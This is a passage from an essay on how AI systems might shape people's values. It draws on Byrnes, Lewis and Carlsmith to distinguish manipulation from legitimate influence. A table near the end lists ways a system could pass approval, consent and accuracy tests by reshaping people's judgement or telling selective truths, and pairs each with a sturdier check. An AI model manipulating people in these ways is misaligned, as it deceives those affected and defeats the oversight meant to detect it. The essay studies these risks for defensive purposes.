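He considers the obvious repairs and finds a fault in each. We could penalise a system for any difference between what people want and what they would have wanted without it, but telling someone a fact can make such a difference. (A defender of this idea replied that the penalty should apply only to final values. Learning that a shop is closed changes a person's plans but not her values.) We could make the system indifferent to what people end up wanting, so that it supplied information without aiming at any result.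 But a good teacher keeps trying until a confused pupil understands, and what the pupil understands will affect what she wants. We could train the system on human judgements of which influence is acceptable, but those judgements can also change.

Some readers thought Byrnes gave up too early. One proposed defining manipulation as using falsehoods or half-truths to make another person act on mistaken beliefs in a way that suits the manipulator. This definition needs no theory of free will and handles the button well, but it doesn't cover a system that steers people by choosing which true things to tell them. Another reader accepted that there is no sharp line but thought human judgement could still draw one well enough to give a future that people would like a great deal.

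People handle most vague words this way, and courts can decide whether someone exerted undue influence over a will without a perfect definition of undue influence. The comparison fails when the party on trial has spent years shaping the judge's opinions. Byrnes is writing about a future system with long-term goals that would look for gaps in any definition, and he draws no conclusion about current chatbots. His argument seems strongest against relying on a system's own understanding of "do not manipulate". It is much weaker against a narrower rule that people enforce, such as a ban on hiding who paid for a message.

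### Power over the next generation

C. S. Lewis had a similar worry about people in *The Abolition of Man*. As Carlsmith explains it, Lewis claims that every gain in human power over nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. If one generation learnt to decide what its descendants would value, it would have power over everyone born afterwards. Those descendants might own wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided what the machines were used for. Lewis calls the few people in control "conditioners".

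Parents have always tried to shape their children, and Lewis does not object to that. He compares a traditional teacher to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, and a conditioner to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. A Roman father who tells his son that it is noble to die for his country may believe it and think that the same standard binds them both. Or he may not believe it, but find it useful for his son to believe it. Even if the lesson is the same in both cases, Lewis thinks only the sincere father is educating his son.

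This test depends on the influencer's reasons, not the person's approval, so nobody can pass it by making the son grateful. A planner whose reason for teaching residents to like asphalt was that it was cheap would fail, however pleased the residents were. But a sincere fanatic would pass, and reasons are hard to observe, especially in a machine.

Lewis thought that teaching differs from conditioning only if there is an objective moral law. Carlsmith answers that if Lewis were right and there were no such law, every parent, artist and friend would be a tyrant, which stretches the word too far. He argues that even without an objective law, we can distinguish kinds of influence that Lewis treats as the same.

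Creating a person with certain values is different from changing the values of someone who already exists. Breaking into someone's house to rewire her brain goes against values she already has. Creating a person who will love joy, when someone else might have existed who cared only for paperclips, overrides nobody's values, and the new person is glad to exist. Most of our influence on distant generations is like creating a person in this way, because our choices affect who will be born.

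Carlsmith also denies that freedom is a fixed quantity, where whatever an ancestor uses is lost to the descendant. If you learnt that a powerful being had created you because you would have the goals you do, you could still leave your job or join the circus, just as you could the day before. On this view, people are free because of how they make their choices now, and every choice has causes of some sort. This also partly answers Byrnes, since a very good predictor of human behaviour could accept this account of freedom. But the account doesn't by itself distinguish counsel from brainwashing, because the person who leaves the house with a rewired brain can also think and choose.

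For people who already exist, Carlsmith therefore considers whether they consented, how well they understood what they were getting into, whether they could decline, and how they were influenced. He would let others try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his neurons, even if both led him to the same opinion. He thinks it would be wrong to force values into people's heads even if those values were objectively true. He allows exceptions for defence. If the only way to stop a man from murdering children were a dart that made him kind, using it would be permissible. The murder he is about to commit justifies the dart, so a harmless eccentric with equally strange values should be left alone.

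He offers no complete theory, and his own examples show why one is needed. A dictator could fill the future with contented, loyal copies of himself. He would have altered nobody, and every copy would be glad to exist, but that gladness is not enough to justify his choice of their values. Real children also fall between creation and alteration, since they are born with few values and acquire the rest over years. In a town that an AI system has run for two generations, the younger residents would have no earlier values to return to or use as a baseline.

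### Tests that the system can reach

A system could pass many of these tests without treating people any better, by changing how they judge what it has done.

| Test | How a system could pass it by shaping people's judgement | A version that is harder to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Does she approve of the change? | Teach her to approve, as part of the change | Ask people whom the system has not reached |
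| Can she stop or turn back? | Leave the exit open and remove her wish to use it | Switch the influence off for a while and see what returns |
| Did she agree beforehand? | Prepare her over many small steps, each of which she accepts | Compare the whole series with what she wanted before the first step |
| Are her beliefs accurate? | Tell her only those truths that lead where the system wants | Have outsiders check what it left out |
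| Is she close to the baseline? | Persuade people to accept a convenient baseline | Compare her with similar people who don't have the system |
| Did the influence take an acceptable route? | Persuade people that a forbidden method is harmless | Fix the list of forbidden methods early and keep records |

Approval afterwards is the easiest test to pass in this way, because all the evidence comes from the mind that the system has changed. Ammann's course-correction test is better, but only if somebody tries the exit instead of asking whether it exists. That trial would also have to last long enough. A weekend without the system would show little, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in people's moral judgements that were still present after 14 days.

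Comparisons with people who don't have the system, bans on particular methods and checks of plain fact resist influence best, because none of them depends on what the changed person thinks of the change. Sen's approach has the same advantage, since whether a resident can reach a park on foot doesn't depend on what she has learnt to want. But these tests are also the least informative about whether a change was good. They would flag both Daniel's and Elsa's love of jazz if an AI system had introduced them to it. Only people's own judgement can separate those cases, and that judgement is the most open to influence.

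It would therefore make sense to use the more robust tests to decide when a change in values needs examining, and to have people who have not undergone the change examine it. The residents of another town could have said, before the lessons, whether they would accept such lessons themselves. Once a system has reached every town, there are no unaffected people left to ask. If a government introduced the system in a few places at a time and kept some places without it for years, it would have a comparison group and judges, though the people in those places might object to waiting.
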